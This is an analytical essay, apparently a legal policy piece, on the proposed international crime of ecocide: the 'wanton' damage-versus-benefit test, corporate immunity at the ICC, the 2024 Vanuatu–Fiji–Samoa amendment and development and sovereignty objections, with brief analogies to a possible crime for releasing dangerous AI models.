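She is guilty in both cases, and the crime was complete when she continued to fill the reservoir after reading the report. If she had the wall reinforced a year later, she would still be guilty for filling the reservoir during that year, although few prosecutors would want to bring the case. If she had stopped at once and sent in repair crews, she would have committed no crime, even if the dam had burst before they finished.

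The collapse would make the evidence easier to present. While the dam stands, the defence can call another engineer to testify that it will last a century, and the judges have to choose between forecasts. After it collapses, the severity of the damage would be hard to dispute. But the prosecutor would still need the report to prove that failure had been substantially likely, since even a sound dam can fail in a freak earthquake.

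In practice, a case is much more likely after a collapse. Before one, a prosecutor would probably need a whistleblower to learn of the report, and ICC judges might decide that the case was not grave enough for the court because no disaster had happened. Christopher Lentz of the University of Chicago, writing in the same forum as Killean, notes that the definition allows for ecocide with no damage. He expects some governments to find the definition too broad and warns that they might refuse to arrest suspects or pay for cases. Endangerment liability may therefore be most useful in trials after disasters, because the prosecutor does not have to prove what caused them.

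### Why the mining company would escape

The ICC can try the executive but not her company, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute gives the court jurisdiction over natural persons only. Killean regards this limit as one of the main barriers to accountability. Boards, committees and layers of managers all contribute to a decision like the one about the dam, so it is difficult to attribute the crime to any one person. If the court does convict an executive, the company can present her as a rogue, replace her and keep the profits. Killean fears that such a trial could even help rehabilitate the company.

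Victims might also lose out. The ICC can order a convicted person to pay reparations, including for restoring the environment, but an executive's savings would rarely cover the cost of cleaning a river. The court can award reparations only to people and organisations, not to the river.

Some lawyers see the focus on individuals as a strength, because the people who make the decisions have more to lose. Mackintosh told the Just Security podcast that company directors care about their reputations and share prices, so the prospect of even a preliminary investigation could affect a boardroom discussion. She said she had no expertise in corporate decision-making, but that some law firms had already issued guidance to clients about ecocide. Rebecca Hamilton, a law professor speaking on the same podcast, was not yet willing to rely on the ICC as a deterrent, because prosecutions were far off and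 would be few.

Killean would extend the ICC's jurisdiction to companies, although she has little hope that states will agree. Robinson suggests a separate treaty under which each member state would make ecocide a crime in its own law. National courts could then hear many more cases than the ICC and, where national law allows it, prosecute companies as well as their executives.

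## How does the "wanton" test weigh damage against benefits?

A lawful project can still be ecocide if the people running it acted wantonly, meaning that they recklessly disregarded damage "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated". Members of the panel explained in Project Syndicate in August 2021 that the test allows for badly needed housing, transport and infrastructure. Without some such test, a minister who approved a hydroelectric dam after reading an honest environmental assessment could be an international criminal.

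### Where the panel found the test

The word "wanton" comes from the war crime of destroying property "unlawfully and wantonly". The Stop Ecocide Foundation's commentary cites two judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal that treated destruction as wanton if the accused intended it or recklessly disregarded its likelihood. The war crime requires destruction to be both unlawful and wanton, but the panel replaced "and" with "or" in its definition of ecocide so that a lawful project could also be criminal.

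The test's weighing of damage against benefits comes from Article 8(2)(b)(iv), the war crime that compares expected harm with the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". Additional Protocol I had already forbidden attacks likely to cause "excessive" civilian harm, and the negotiators at Rome added "clearly", presumably to avoid imprisoning commanders for borderline decisions. The panel kept "clearly" but left out "concrete and direct". As a result, a mining company could cite the industries that might one day grow up around its mine, although a general could not justify destroying a wetland with such a speculative benefit. States could easily restore those words, which would matter even more for AI companies because their promised benefits are enormous and mostly in the future.

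The panel justified the weighing by appealing to sustainable development, which a UN commission defined in 1987 as development that meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Much environmental law applies this principle by requiring officials to compare a project's benefits with the harm it would do. The panel's test includes this comparison but does not mention future generations.

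### A mine worth $500 million

Suppose a company plans a lawful mine that it expects to bring $500 million in wages, taxes and profits. Its own experts predict that the waste will permanently poison a river, causing $600 million in damage. A sensible government would probably refuse permission. But the damage exceeds the benefits by only a fifth, and such forecasts are seldom that accurate. If the damage turned out 10% lower and the benefits 10% higher, the mine would do more good than harm, by $550 million to $540 million. With a margin this narrow, a court could hardly call the damage clearly excessive.

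Now suppose the experts put the damage at $5 billion, ten times the benefits. Even if their estimate of the damage were twice the true figure and their estimate of the benefits half the true figure, the damage would still be two and a half times the benefits. A manager who read those estimates and went ahead would probably have acted wantonly. The commentary does not specify where between these two cases the ratio becomes high enough.

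The definition also leaves judges to decide what to count in the figures. Suppose the $5 billion disaster has a one-in-five chance of happening, which the judges accept as a substantial likelihood, and the harm would come fifty years from now. Suppose also that $400 million of the benefits would go to foreign shareholders, and that the manager expects metal prices to soar and honestly puts the benefits at $4 billion. The table shows what happens if the judges take account of each of these facts separately.

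| What the judges take into account | Damage | Benefits | Damage divided by benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original figures | $5 billion | $500 million | 10 |
| The one-in-five chance | $1 billion | $500 million | 2 |
| The fifty-year delay, discounted at 5% a year | $436 million | $500 million | 0.9 |
| Only the benefits to local people | $5 billion | $100 million | 50 |
| The manager's own forecast of benefits | $5 billion | $4 billion | 1.25 |

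The same mine could be an atrocity or a modest success, depending on choices that the drafters did not make.

**Probability.** The definition refers to damage that "would be" excessive, which suggests that judges should weigh the full $5 billion rather than multiply it by its probability. This question hardly arises for the war crime, because the attacker has to know that the attack "will cause" the damage. The panel lowered the required likelihood but did not adjust the comparison. Leaving probability out of the comparison is probably the better reading. The prosecutor already has to prove a substantial likelihood, which excludes remote dangers, and multiplying would count the same doubt in the accused's favor twice.

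Economists usually count future costs at less than their full value. At 5% a year, a dollar of damage fifty years away counts as about nine cents. At 1%, the mine's damage would still count as about $3 billion. A high rate would make slow harm the easiest to excuse, which would be perverse in a law against long-term damage. Robinson has suggested giving judges a list of principles to guide the weighing, including fairness between generations and the rule that polluters pay. An instruction not to discount irreversible damage would be clearer.

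The definition of ecocide does not say whose assessment of the damage and benefits matters. *Why the IEPs Draft Definition of Ecocide Cannot Work*, a comment on the debate website ICC Forum, applies the test to the Nam Theun 2 dam in Laos. When it was built, the dam accounted for 42% of the country's generating capacity, but it also flooded forests, reduced fish stocks and displaced more than six thousand indigenous people. The government, the investors and the displaced families would assess those results very differently.

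If shareholders' profits count in full as a benefit, a mining company could make its mine look less criminal by charging more for the metal. Judges should therefore count the gain to society as a whole and ignore money that merely moves from one person to another.

The test's wording leaves unclear whose estimate of the damage counts. "Reckless disregard" describes the manager's state of mind, but damage that "would be" excessive sounds like a fact for the judges to decide. The law of war contains both approaches. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which help its judges apply the Statute, instead require that the attacker himself judged the harm would be clearly excessive, and judges assess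 this using the information he had.

If judges followed the ICC's approach for ecocide, the manager might be acquitted because she was optimistic about metal prices. Killean thinks making guilt depend on the accused's own assessment of the benefits would cause much uncertainty at trial. States could avoid this by requiring proof that the manager knew the relevant facts, and letting the judges decide whether the damage those facts indicated was clearly excessive.

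**Losses without a price.** Suppose the poisoning wipes out a small fish that lives only in that river and that nobody eats or sells. The experts' estimate of $600 million probably leaves this loss out. The definition does not require judges to weigh damage and benefits in money, and it counts harm to an entire species as widespread, so they could decide that the extinction makes the damage clearly excessive. But they would have no guidance on how to compare a species with $500 million. Killean doubts that anyone can meaningfully weigh such losses against economic benefits.

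### Does the test excuse too much?

Many environmental lawyers object to weighing at all. Elliot Winter (2023), in *Stop Ecocide International's Blueprint for Ecocide Is Compromised by Anthropocentrism*, calls the test an "escape hatch" for people who destroy the environment. Anthropocentrism here means valuing nature only for its usefulness to people. Winter thinks the panel weakened its definition to please governments, and that this was futile because the definition is too weak for states that want to stop the destruction and too strong for those that don't. He would rather have the International Law Commission define the crime, which seems optimistic because the Commission dropped a separate environmental crime from its draft code in 1996.

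Heller makes the simplest version of the objection in *Ecocide and Anthropocentric Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2021). He thinks it should be a crime to knowingly go ahead with a project that cannot avoid a substantial likelihood of severe and either widespread or long-term damage, however useful the project is. He would accept a crime that weighs damage against benefits, but would call it a crime against humanity rather than ecocide.

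Christina Voigt, the panel member, replied on Twitter that the weighing applies only to lawful acts. Without the weighing, she wrote, the crime would cover every new railway, motorway, school and hospital, and perhaps even wind farms and hydroelectric plants. She thought this would guarantee that the campaign failed. Heller found it remarkable that she would suggest building a school might do damage on this scale. He also cited WWF's Norwegian branch, which concluded that companies can build wind farms in the North Sea without significant environmental damage if they plan properly.

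Heller is right about schools and hospitals, and Voigt weakened her case by mentioning them. But Voigt is right about large dams, which can do severe and permanent damage even when engineers build them well. Governments that depend on hydroelectric power would probably not support a definition that made their energy ministers criminals.

Robinson gives a better defence of the panel in the 2024 article *Experts must confront challenging aspects of defining ecocide*. He imagines that Company A emits 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for trivial benefits, while Company B emits 18 million tonnes to meet an essential need of hundreds of millions of people in the least harmful way available. A law based only on the size of the damage would treat Company B as worse, and any threshold that covered Company A would also cover Company B. He also points out that companies could avoid such a law by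 splitting into smaller ones, which would probably pollute more in total. He thinks criminal courts are the wrong place to decide how a whole society should produce its food and energy.

These arguments show that a definition needs some way to identify irresponsible conduct, but they do not show that the panel found the right one. Robinson neither defends nor attacks the panel's formula. He suggests asking whether the activity meets a pressing need, whether its long-term benefits outweigh the harm, whether it is the least harmful alternative, and whether the operator took all feasible precautions. The panel's test covers only the comparison of benefits and harm.

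Suppose a mine would bring $6 billion in benefits and do $5 billion of damage, and that a $50 million lining for the waste reservoir would prevent nearly all of the damage. A manager who leaves out the lining to save money has behaved appallingly, but the damage does not exceed the mine's benefits. A prosecutor could argue that the judges should weigh the damage only against the $50 million saved by leaving out the lining. The defence would answer, as it could over the unrepaired tank, that an omission is not an act. A rule against deliberately failing to take affordable precautions, which Robinson listed among the options in 2021, would cover this case.

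Killean accepts that the crime needs an element of wrongdoing, but she would remove the word "clearly" from the test and consider replacing it with one that is easier to satisfy, such as the "unjustified risk" test that some national laws use. Without "clearly", the manager of the $600 million mine could go to prison because of a 20% gap between two forecasts. Robinson rightly argues that any such test has to be narrow, because it would be unfair to leave business leaders in that much doubt about whether they were committing a crime.

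A more promising option is Killean's proposal to make some harms criminal however large the benefit. She suggests the extinction of a species and the complete destruction of a unique ecosystem. An absolute ban would protect the fish in the poisoned river and be easier to understand in advance than any weighing test. As a precedent, she cites Additional Protocol I, whose ban on environmental damage in war applies regardless of the military benefit. The precedent is imperfect, because governments added a weighing test when they turned that ban into a crime for individuals in the Rome Statute. An absolute ban would also need exceptions, but these are rare enough to list. For example, health workers are trying to wipe out the Guinea worm, a parasite that causes terrible suffering.

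### How much should harm to humans count?

Critics also disagree about whether human suffering belongs in the definition. In *Of Ecocide and Misanthropy* (Opinio Juris, 2026), Gillett and Gupta think that killing many people in a Manhattan apartment building might be ecocide, because the panel's definitions of "severe" and "widespread" both mention harm to people. They would consider harm to people only when judging how grave a case is.

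A court would probably reject the apartment example, since "severe" still requires harm to an element of the environment and ICC judges must resolve ambiguity in the accused's favour. But the environment includes the biosphere, which includes people, so the drafters should state that harm to people alone is not enough.

Robinson has gone further in defending human interests. He argues that scholars have wrongly treated any concern for human well-being as suspect, according to *Humans matter too*, Promise Institute Europe's summary of his article of that name. Gillett and Gupta replied that they wanted to give nature priority, not to exclude people. Robinson (2026), *The Improved Ecocide Conversation Begins*, welcomed this and said the remaining question was how to balance the interests in a suitably nature-centred way. The two sides now seem to disagree mainly about who should do the balancing,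 and when.

### Can a criminal court apply the test?

Gillett and Gupta want lawmakers to do the balancing in advance. In the second part of their Opinio Juris article, they object that the panel's test leaves judges to decide after the event whether a project was reasonable, so nobody can know beforehand what the law forbids. They favour a list of criminal acts, with an excuse for people who relied in good faith on the applicable law. Gillett's own draft exempts conduct only if it complied strictly with international law and a competent national authority had approved it. This would help with permits, but much of the uncertainty would remain, because international environmental law contains so few firm rules that judges would often have to decide what strict compliance meant.

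In response to the complaint about uncertainty, Robinson argues that governments have already accepted a similar test for war crimes. He adds that courts have far more experience reviewing environmental impact assessments than applying the war crime in Article 8(2)(b)(iv). ICC Forum counters that military advantage is much narrower than social and economic benefit, and that a single attack, such as Iraq's burning of the Kuwaiti oil wells, is easier to assess than a development project.

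Courts have struggled even with the narrower idea. The trial judges in Galić's case said that shelling a crowd of about 200 people at a football match would plainly have been excessive even if soldiers were present, but they convicted him of attacking civilians, not of launching a disproportionate attack. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal found that forces under the Croatian general Ante Gotovina had fired disproportionately at a Serb leader's home in the town of Knin. The appeal judges rejected that finding in 2012, partly because the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage, and acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two.

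The lack of ICC convictions under Article 8(2)(b)(iv) is unsurprising because most of the court's cases come from civil wars, which the clause does not cover. Prosecutors who can show that an attacker aimed at civilians also do not need to prove that the harm was excessive. And the court had convicted only ten people of any crime when Winter wrote. This record is too limited to show that weighing tests cannot work, but it gives prosecutors little precedent.

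A prosecutor might find it easier to prove excessive damage against a mining company than against an army. Generals rarely write down the benefit they expect from an attack, and they can keep their reasons secret. A company borrowing money for a mine has to tell its lenders how much it expects to earn, and in many countries it has to publish an assessment of the environmental damage. In a case like the $5 billion mine, the prosecution could take both estimates from the company's files.

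## Where does the 2024 proposal to amend the Rome Statute stand?

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa filed their amendment on 9 September 2024. It was still pending before the ICC's member states on 20 November 2026, according to Global Voices. Meanwhile, the court's prosecutors have begun to pursue environmental damage under the four existing crimes, which does not require a vote by member states.

### What the three states filed

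The text of the ecocide proposal is in an annex to the *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024). ICC member states amend the Rome Statute through the Assembly of States Parties, where each has one vote. The Assembly's working group examines proposed amendments first. The report lists the proposal under Vanuatu alone because Vanuatu presented it.

The proposal would add ecocide to the list of crimes in Article 5 and define it in a new Article 8 *ter*. It would also add a preamble paragraph expressing concern that "the environment is daily threatened by severe destruction and deterioration". The three states kept the 2021 panel's definition and did not adopt the list of acts or the different "wanton" test that critics had requested. They probably thought it unwise to reopen the text before negotiations began.

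The new material is in the draft Elements of Crimes, which the Assembly's secretariat circulated on 6 November 2024. Elements guide the judges but must be consistent with the Statute. This draft addresses some criticisms of the 2021 definition.

The proposal specifies that "acts" include omissions and cumulative acts, which the panel had mentioned only in its commentary. The three states add in their commentary that other crimes in the Statute also use the word "acts", and that judges have interpreted it to cover culpable omissions. The wording would therefore weaken the defence of a manager who never repairs a leaking tank.

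The draft also gives the "wanton" test an objective part. The judges would compare the damage and benefits that were foreseeable at the time of the conduct, instead of relying on the accused's own forecast. The mine manager put the benefits at $4 billion when the experts put them at $500 million. Her optimism would no longer change the comparison, and would matter only to whether she had been reckless. It seems right that a manager who had studied the metal market carefully and got it wrong would probably be acquitted, while one who had never looked into it could be convicted.

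According to the commentary, reckless disregard covers people who are ignorant because they were indifferent to their environmental duties. An executive who makes sure no engineer's report reaches her could therefore meet that element, but a separate element still requires her to have known that severe damage was substantially likely.

The accused would need to know the facts that made their conduct unlawful, but not the law itself. For example, an operator who kept filling a dam she knew had failed its inspection could not defend herself by saying she didn't know the law forbade it. The commentary suggests that states might allow a defence for someone who reasonably relied on an official body that later turned out to have no authority. The commentary does not specify how serious the illegality must be.

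The commentary also correctly claims that the definition excludes lawful, useful, responsibly run activities that do less environmental harm than the alternatives. But the definition could exclude irresponsible ones too, such as the profitable mine without a lining.

### How an amendment becomes law

Article 121 of the Rome Statute sets out the procedure.

1. A member state sends its text to the UN Secretary-General, who circulates it to the other members.
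2. At least three months later, the Assembly decides at its next meeting whether to take up the proposal. A majority of the states present and voting is enough. The Assembly can deal with the proposal itself or call a review conference.
3. The states try to reach consensus. If they fail, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states.
4. Each state decides whether to accept the amendment. For an amendment to the crimes, Article 121(5) provides that it takes effect for a state one year after that state deposits its acceptance.

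The working group does not appear in Article 121. The Assembly created it in 2009 to consider proposals before states decide on them.

The three-month wait ruled out a formal decision in 2024. Even if the Secretary-General had circulated the ecocide proposal on the day he received it, the wait would have ended on 9 December, two days after that year's session closed.

Two-thirds of the 125 member states is 84. The threshold counts all members, not just those who vote, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Far fewer than 84 members support the proposal. *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly* (Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025), written for the association of lawyers who practise at the ICC, reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared its support in October 2024, the first African state to do so. It reports that Nigeria, the Republic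 of the Congo and Burundi followed in 2025. Burundi left the ICC in 2017, so it has no vote.

The campaign claims more support than this. Stop Ecocide's *Criminal law addressing severe environmental harm* reports more than 30 government endorsements, but names only four states in connection with the amendment, the three sponsors and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2025 members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature passed a resolution supporting the recognition of ecocide as a crime. According to The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, Jojo Mehta, who runs Stop Ecocide International, said that 46 states voted, with more in favour than abstaining and only a handful against. She named Oman, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Norway among the opponents, of which only Norway belongs to the ICC.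 The vote is encouraging for the campaign, but governments risk little by endorsing an idea at a conservation congress, whereas accepting an amendment could expose their own ministers to prosecution.

If adopted, the amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, and states accept amendments slowly. In 2019 the Assembly adopted an amendment making it a war crime to starve civilians in a civil war. By November 2024, only 18 states had ratified it. According to the working group's report, 46 states have ratified the amendments on aggression, which a review conference adopted in 2010. A crime of ecocide would threaten more commercial interests than a ban on starving civilians, so there is little reason to expect states to ratify it faster. If they ratified it at the same rate as the aggression amendments, about two-thirds of the members would still not be bound by it 14 years after its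 adoption.

A hostile state could also argue that parts of the ecocide proposal need acceptance by seven-eighths of the members, or 110 states. Article 121(5) covers only changes to Articles 5 to 8. Other amendments fall under Article 121(4), and they bind all members once that many accept them. The proposal adds a paragraph to the preamble and would probably need a change to Article 9. This objection probably would not succeed, because states adopted the whole aggression package under Article 121(5), including a change to Article 9. Dropping the preamble paragraph would weaken the objection further, with almost no loss to the proposal.

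### Two years in the working group

The working group met twice in 2024. Vanuatu introduced the amendment at the first meeting, on 9 September, and the draft Elements at the second, on 6 November. The chair invited all delegations to comment on the proposals. The group's report records that states questioned Sierra Leone about its proposal to add the slave trade to the Statute, but it does not record what any state other than Vanuatu said about ecocide. The group recommended regular meetings in 2025 and made no decision on ecocide.

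Aggression then took up most of the group's time. The group met at least monthly from January 2025 to prepare for a special session in July on the court's power to try that crime, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap*. Vanuatu was one of the five states that had proposed strengthening that power, so ecocide's main sponsor was also working on aggression. Mehta told The Brussels Times that the group had concentrated on aggression that year, but that its members considered the ecocide discussions significant and meant to continue them.

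In its annual resolution of 5 December 2025, the Assembly of States Parties (2025) welcomed the group's report and urged members to ratify amendments they had already adopted. The passage on amendments does not mention ecocide. The Assembly also scheduled more work on aggression, with a meeting in 2027 and another special session in 2029, and noted that a subgroup had been set up for that purpose. Two experts on aggression addressed the subgroup on 23 April 2026, according to GIPA (2026), an institute that works to prevent aggressive war. It is unclear whether the full group returned to ecocide that year.

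A separate subgroup could in principle leave the main group more time for ecocide. But the same diplomats often cover both groups, and small delegations like Vanuatu's have few people to send.

The Assembly's 2026 session was due to run from 30 November to 7 December. According to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026), the organisers moved it from New York to The Hague because of American sanctions and visa restrictions. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) reports that they also cut it from eleven days to eight. Libnanews lists the budget, a general debate and cooperation with the court on the agenda, but not ecocide.

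The politics have also become less favorable to expanding the court's role. Before the session, Human Rights Watch warned of press reports that some members wanted to exempt heads of state or limit the court's power over citizens of non-party states. Governments considering such concessions are unlikely to add a crime aimed at heads of state and oil executives in the same year. Weiss and colleagues support the ecocide amendment but concede that the court is not currently equipped for it. They say it would need at least environmental scientists and forensic ecologists, and that its funding is already uncertain.

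Article 121 has no provision for proposals to lapse, so the ecocide proposal could remain pending for a very long time. In 2024, proposals that the Assembly had referred to the working group in 2009 were still pending, including Mexico's to make the use of nuclear weapons a war crime. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI crime, which would have to go through the same procedure. Governments have understood the proven danger of nuclear weapons for decades, but Mexico's proposal has not advanced, largely because powerful states rely on those weapons. Several governments now see frontier AI as important to their security and prosperity, and may be just as reluctant to support an AI crime.

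### What prosecutors can do without an amendment

In December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office published a policy called *Addressing Environmental Damage Through the Rome Statute*. It covers existing crimes that people commit by damaging the environment or that result in environmental damage. The office promised to make these cases a strategic priority and to help national authorities prosecute such conduct, according to The Brussels Times. Costa Rica, France, Germany, Panama and the Marshall Islands co-hosted the launch at the Assembly.

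The policy applies in peacetime as well as war. Suppose a militia poisons a river to drive thousands of villagers off land that contains gold. Forcing people from their homes is a crime against humanity if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so prosecutors could charge the militia's commander even without a war. They could also charge a mining director who deliberately helped him, if the crime took place in a member state or the director was a citizen of one.

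The mining executive who keeps filling a dangerous dam would still be beyond their reach, because she is not attacking anybody. Mehta calls reckless harm in peacetime the most obvious gap in the policy. She campaigns for the amendment, so she has an interest in emphasising it, but she is right about the law, because a prosecutor's policy can change which cases the office pursues but cannot create a crime.

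For environmental damage in war, prosecutors still have to meet the demanding standard in Article 8. According to Global Voices, analysts at the Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British charity, note that the policy leaves that standard ambiguous and does not address the ecocide proposal. Others doubt that the prosecutor's office has enough money and staff.

A similar policy on AI would have a similar gap. Prosecutors could use the existing crimes against a commander who used an AI model to plan a massacre of civilians. They would have great difficulty charging an executive who released a model knowing that it would probably help a stranger make a biological weapon, because she would not be taking part in an attack or trying to help one. Punishing that kind of recklessness at the ICC would require an amendment to the Rome Statute.

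The prosecutor's office said in September 2026 that it had "moved into the implementation stage" of its environmental work. The office said it had received many communications about alleged crimes with an environmental dimension and was building a network of environmental enforcement agencies, experts and campaign groups. In September 2025 Weiss and colleagues found that the office had not charged anyone with an environmental crime in more than twenty years, and argued that it could have considered such charges over the destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam.

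## Would an ecocide crime hinder development or infringe sovereignty?

The arguments reluctant governments would probably make against the ecocide amendment are easier to find in academic work and in fifty years of disputes over environmental treaties than in the 2024 report of the Assembly of States Parties.

### The right to industrialise

At the 1972 Stockholm conference where Palme talked about ecocide, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, asked whether poverty and need were not the greatest polluters, and said the environment could not improve while people stayed poor. Applied to ecocide, the argument is that Britain and the United States felled their forests, dammed their rivers and burned their coal when nobody could go to prison for it, while ministers in a country that did the same today might face trial in The Hague.

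Hamilton, in *Criminalizing Ecocide* (2025), agrees that it would be unjust to suddenly criminalise what rich countries have profited from for decades. Cambridge academics Adam Branch and Liana Minkova add that the ICC cannot try acts committed before a crime takes effect. An ecocide law would therefore not cover the damage that industrialised countries have already done, and would direct attention to the countries industrialising now.

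Climate treaties deal with this problem by giving countries different duties. The UN climate convention of 1992 adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits only for developed countries. George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, writing that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. A criminal statute cannot easily make such distinctions, because it defines each crime the same way for everyone.

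Supporters of the amendment reply that the "wanton" test protects legitimate projects because judges must weigh damage against benefits. This should especially help poorer countries, since a dam that brings people their first electricity does more good than one that makes electricity slightly cheaper. But the help depends on how judges measure benefits. Suppose two identical dams each supply a million homes, and each home pays $1,500 a year for electricity in a rich country and $50 in a poor one. Judges who valued the electricity by what people pay would put the benefit at $1.5 billion a year in the rich country and $50 million in the poor one. Drafters could prevent this by telling judges to consider how badly people need what a project provides.

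Hamilton shows that the test could also become stricter over time. She imagines a developer lawfully felling an entire rainforest for housing and other development that would lift three million people out of poverty. One prosecutor might think this benefit sufficient, while a later one who cared more about nature for its own sake might require that ten million people escape poverty. The definition would not have changed, and the country's voters would have had no say in the stricter standard. Hamilton still supports some kind of balancing test, because people cannot stop damaging nature overnight.

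The claim that ecocide would bar poor countries from industrialising is therefore exaggerated. Damage has to be "clearly" excessive, and few prosecutors would want to argue in court that a project's damage clearly outweighed lifting three million people out of poverty. Uncertainty about the test is a more serious problem, because a cautious bank might refuse to lend for a dam even if no court would have convicted anyone for building it. The test also doesn't protect projects that break the law. These are probably more common in countries with slow permit offices and few inspectors, which is another reason to count only serious violations as "unlawful".

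### Sovereignty over natural resources

In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. Many of its members had just won independence and wanted control of mines and oil fields run by foreign companies. Governments still rely on this principle. In September 2019, after weeks of fires in the Amazon, Brazil's then president, Jair Bolsonaro, told the General Assembly that it was a fallacy to call the forest the heritage of humankind.

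Branch and Minkova fear that an ecocide crime could be used to discredit national development plans in Africa, as Western states and environmental organisations used conservation after independence. In their worst case, foreign powers would justify military intervention as a way to save nature. They also object that an ecocide conviction would endorse one view of how a society should develop, and that the judges would not be accountable to the people affected.

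One reply is that sovereignty has never included a right to damage other countries. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that states may exploit their own resources under their own policies, but must make sure activities under their control do not damage the environment elsewhere. The International Court of Justice went further in a July 2025 advisory opinion, which Vanuatu had led the campaign to obtain. Rosemary Mwanza, a Kenyan law lecturer, reports that the court held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to the climate system. The court also rejected the argument that climate change has too many causes for the duty to apply.

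Mwanza concludes that a crime of ecocide would not introduce new moral standards. States must already prevent "significant" harm, so severe and widespread damage is an aggravated case of something international law already condemns. This is a good answer to a government that lets its factories poison a neighbour's river. It is weaker for damage within a state's own borders, which the definition of ecocide also covers. A government that let a mine wipe out a fish found only in one of its own lakes might breach a biodiversity treaty, but it could claim much more plausibly that the matter was its own business. Mwanza also acknowledges that the opinion concerns the duty of states and does not establish that any official who breaches that duty is a criminal.

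The other common reply is that complementarity leaves the first decision to national courts, but this protection is limited because it applies to criminal investigations and not to development policy. Suppose a minister approves a dam after a careful public inquiry, and national prosecutors see nothing to investigate. The ICC's judges have held that a case is admissible if no state is investigating or prosecuting it, so the inquiry would not keep the ICC out. To keep it out, national prosecutors would have to open a genuine criminal investigation of the minister. Poorer states are also more likely to be found unable to hold a trial.

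The best answer to the sovereignty objection is that the amendment would bind only states that accept it, so a government that doesn't want foreign judges reviewing its dams could decline. But the governments with the most to hide are the most likely to decline.

### Would the court again try the weak?

Branch and Minkova base their main argument on whom the ICC has pursued. By October 2022 all its suspects had been nationals of African countries, except for three people wanted over the war in Georgia. Most of those who had faced proceedings were rebels or officials who had lost power. The governments of Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had asked the court to investigate, and its prosecutors then mostly charged rebels and political opponents. In 2021 the prosecutor chose to focus on the Taliban and Islamic State in Afghanistan and gave lower priority to alleged crimes by American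 forces.

This pattern exists because the court depends on governments for evidence and arrests. Branch and Minkova expect the same dependence to shape ecocide cases. If a foreign company and a local minister destroyed a forest together, the minister would be easier to catch.

Hamilton worries about people with even less power. She imagines a trial of cocoa farmers in Ghana or Côte d'Ivoire who have destroyed thousands of acres of tropical forest. The court would record in detail what the farmers did without ever discussing the demand for chocolate in rich countries. She also thinks prosecutors might rather charge an African official for plundering his country's resources than a wealthy businessman with an American passport, and might favour beautiful landscapes over ugly but valuable ones.

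The ICC would probably not try a cocoa farmer, because a single smallholder clears too little land to meet the threshold and it is unclear whether judges could add together the acts of different people. National prosecutors are the greater danger. Governments have already removed indigenous people from in or near World Heritage sites in Thailand, Kenya and Tanzania, and Branch and Minkova describe states treating herders and subsistence farmers as criminals in the name of conservation. A national ecocide law would give such governments a more frightening charge to use. Complementarity would make this worse, because it lets them decide first whether to prosecute. The ICC can step in when a state shields a suspect, but the rule was not designed to protect people from overzealous prosecution.

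Some supporters think making ecocide a crime would instead make the court fairer. Hamilton quotes Mackintosh and Lisa Oldring, who argued in 2022 that the new crime could help the court answer the accusation that it targets Africa and the global south. The court's range has widened since then, with arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu. Nine of the sixteen situations before it in September 2025 were in Africa, according to Christopher Lentz's list in the same forum as Killean.

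But a warrant does not always lead to a trial. According to Lentz, the number of people the court was publicly seeking rose from twelve in December 2021 to thirty-three in December 2025. Mongolia and Tajikistan did not arrest Putin, and Hungary did not arrest Netanyahu, although all three countries were members of the court. The Philippines did hand over Rodrigo Duterte, who was no longer president. Branch and Minkova describe the typical defendant as somebody who has lost power or never had it, which is still fairly accurate for the people who reach the courtroom.

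Hamilton says the panel's "wanton" test weighs human benefits only against damage to the environment. She would change the test so that judges also count harm to people. When a dam destroys a river's fish, for example, they would count the loss to the families who lived on the fish. Her criticism is a little unfair, since the panel's definition of "severe" damage includes grave effects on human life and on cultural or economic resources. Still, naming these losses explicitly in the test would help, because the people who bear them are often poor and have little influence over the official estimates.

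### What the sponsors prove

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed the amendment, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo backs it. Bangladesh, Vanuatu and Samoa hosted the presentation of the definition to the Assembly in 2021, according to Stop Ecocide's *Our Foundation’s statement to the Assembly of States Parties*. Their support is good evidence against the charge that rich countries are imposing the crime on poor ones.

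Support from small island states and Congo does not show that poor countries in general want an ecocide crime. Small islands suffer greatly from other countries' emissions and have little heavy industry to lose. Congo's support is stronger evidence because it has huge forests and many mines, but the ICC has also prosecuted rebels at its government's request. The government may expect ecocide charges to fall on armed groups that loot its minerals, and not on its own officials. Lentz reports that 59 states have said they are open to including an environmental crime in the planned treaty on crimes against humanity, which is much wider support but for a different crime.

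States that accepted the ecocide amendment would expose their own officials to prosecution first. Eco-Business' *Ecocide* points out that China, India, the United States and Russia are all major emitters and all outside the court. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* quotes a commentator who doubts for this reason that the amendment would achieve much. ICC members that rejected the amendment would also keep their nationals beyond its reach, even for damage done abroad. Branch and Minkova note that the UN Security Council could in principle refer cases without these limits, but its permanent members are unlikely to target companies linked to themselves. Jan Wouters, a Belgian international lawyer quoted by Eco-Business, told the news outlet Context that national ecocide laws might be a better first step. Such laws would avoid some of the ICC's problems but would not restrain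 a government that abuses them.

### Which objections would an AI crime face?

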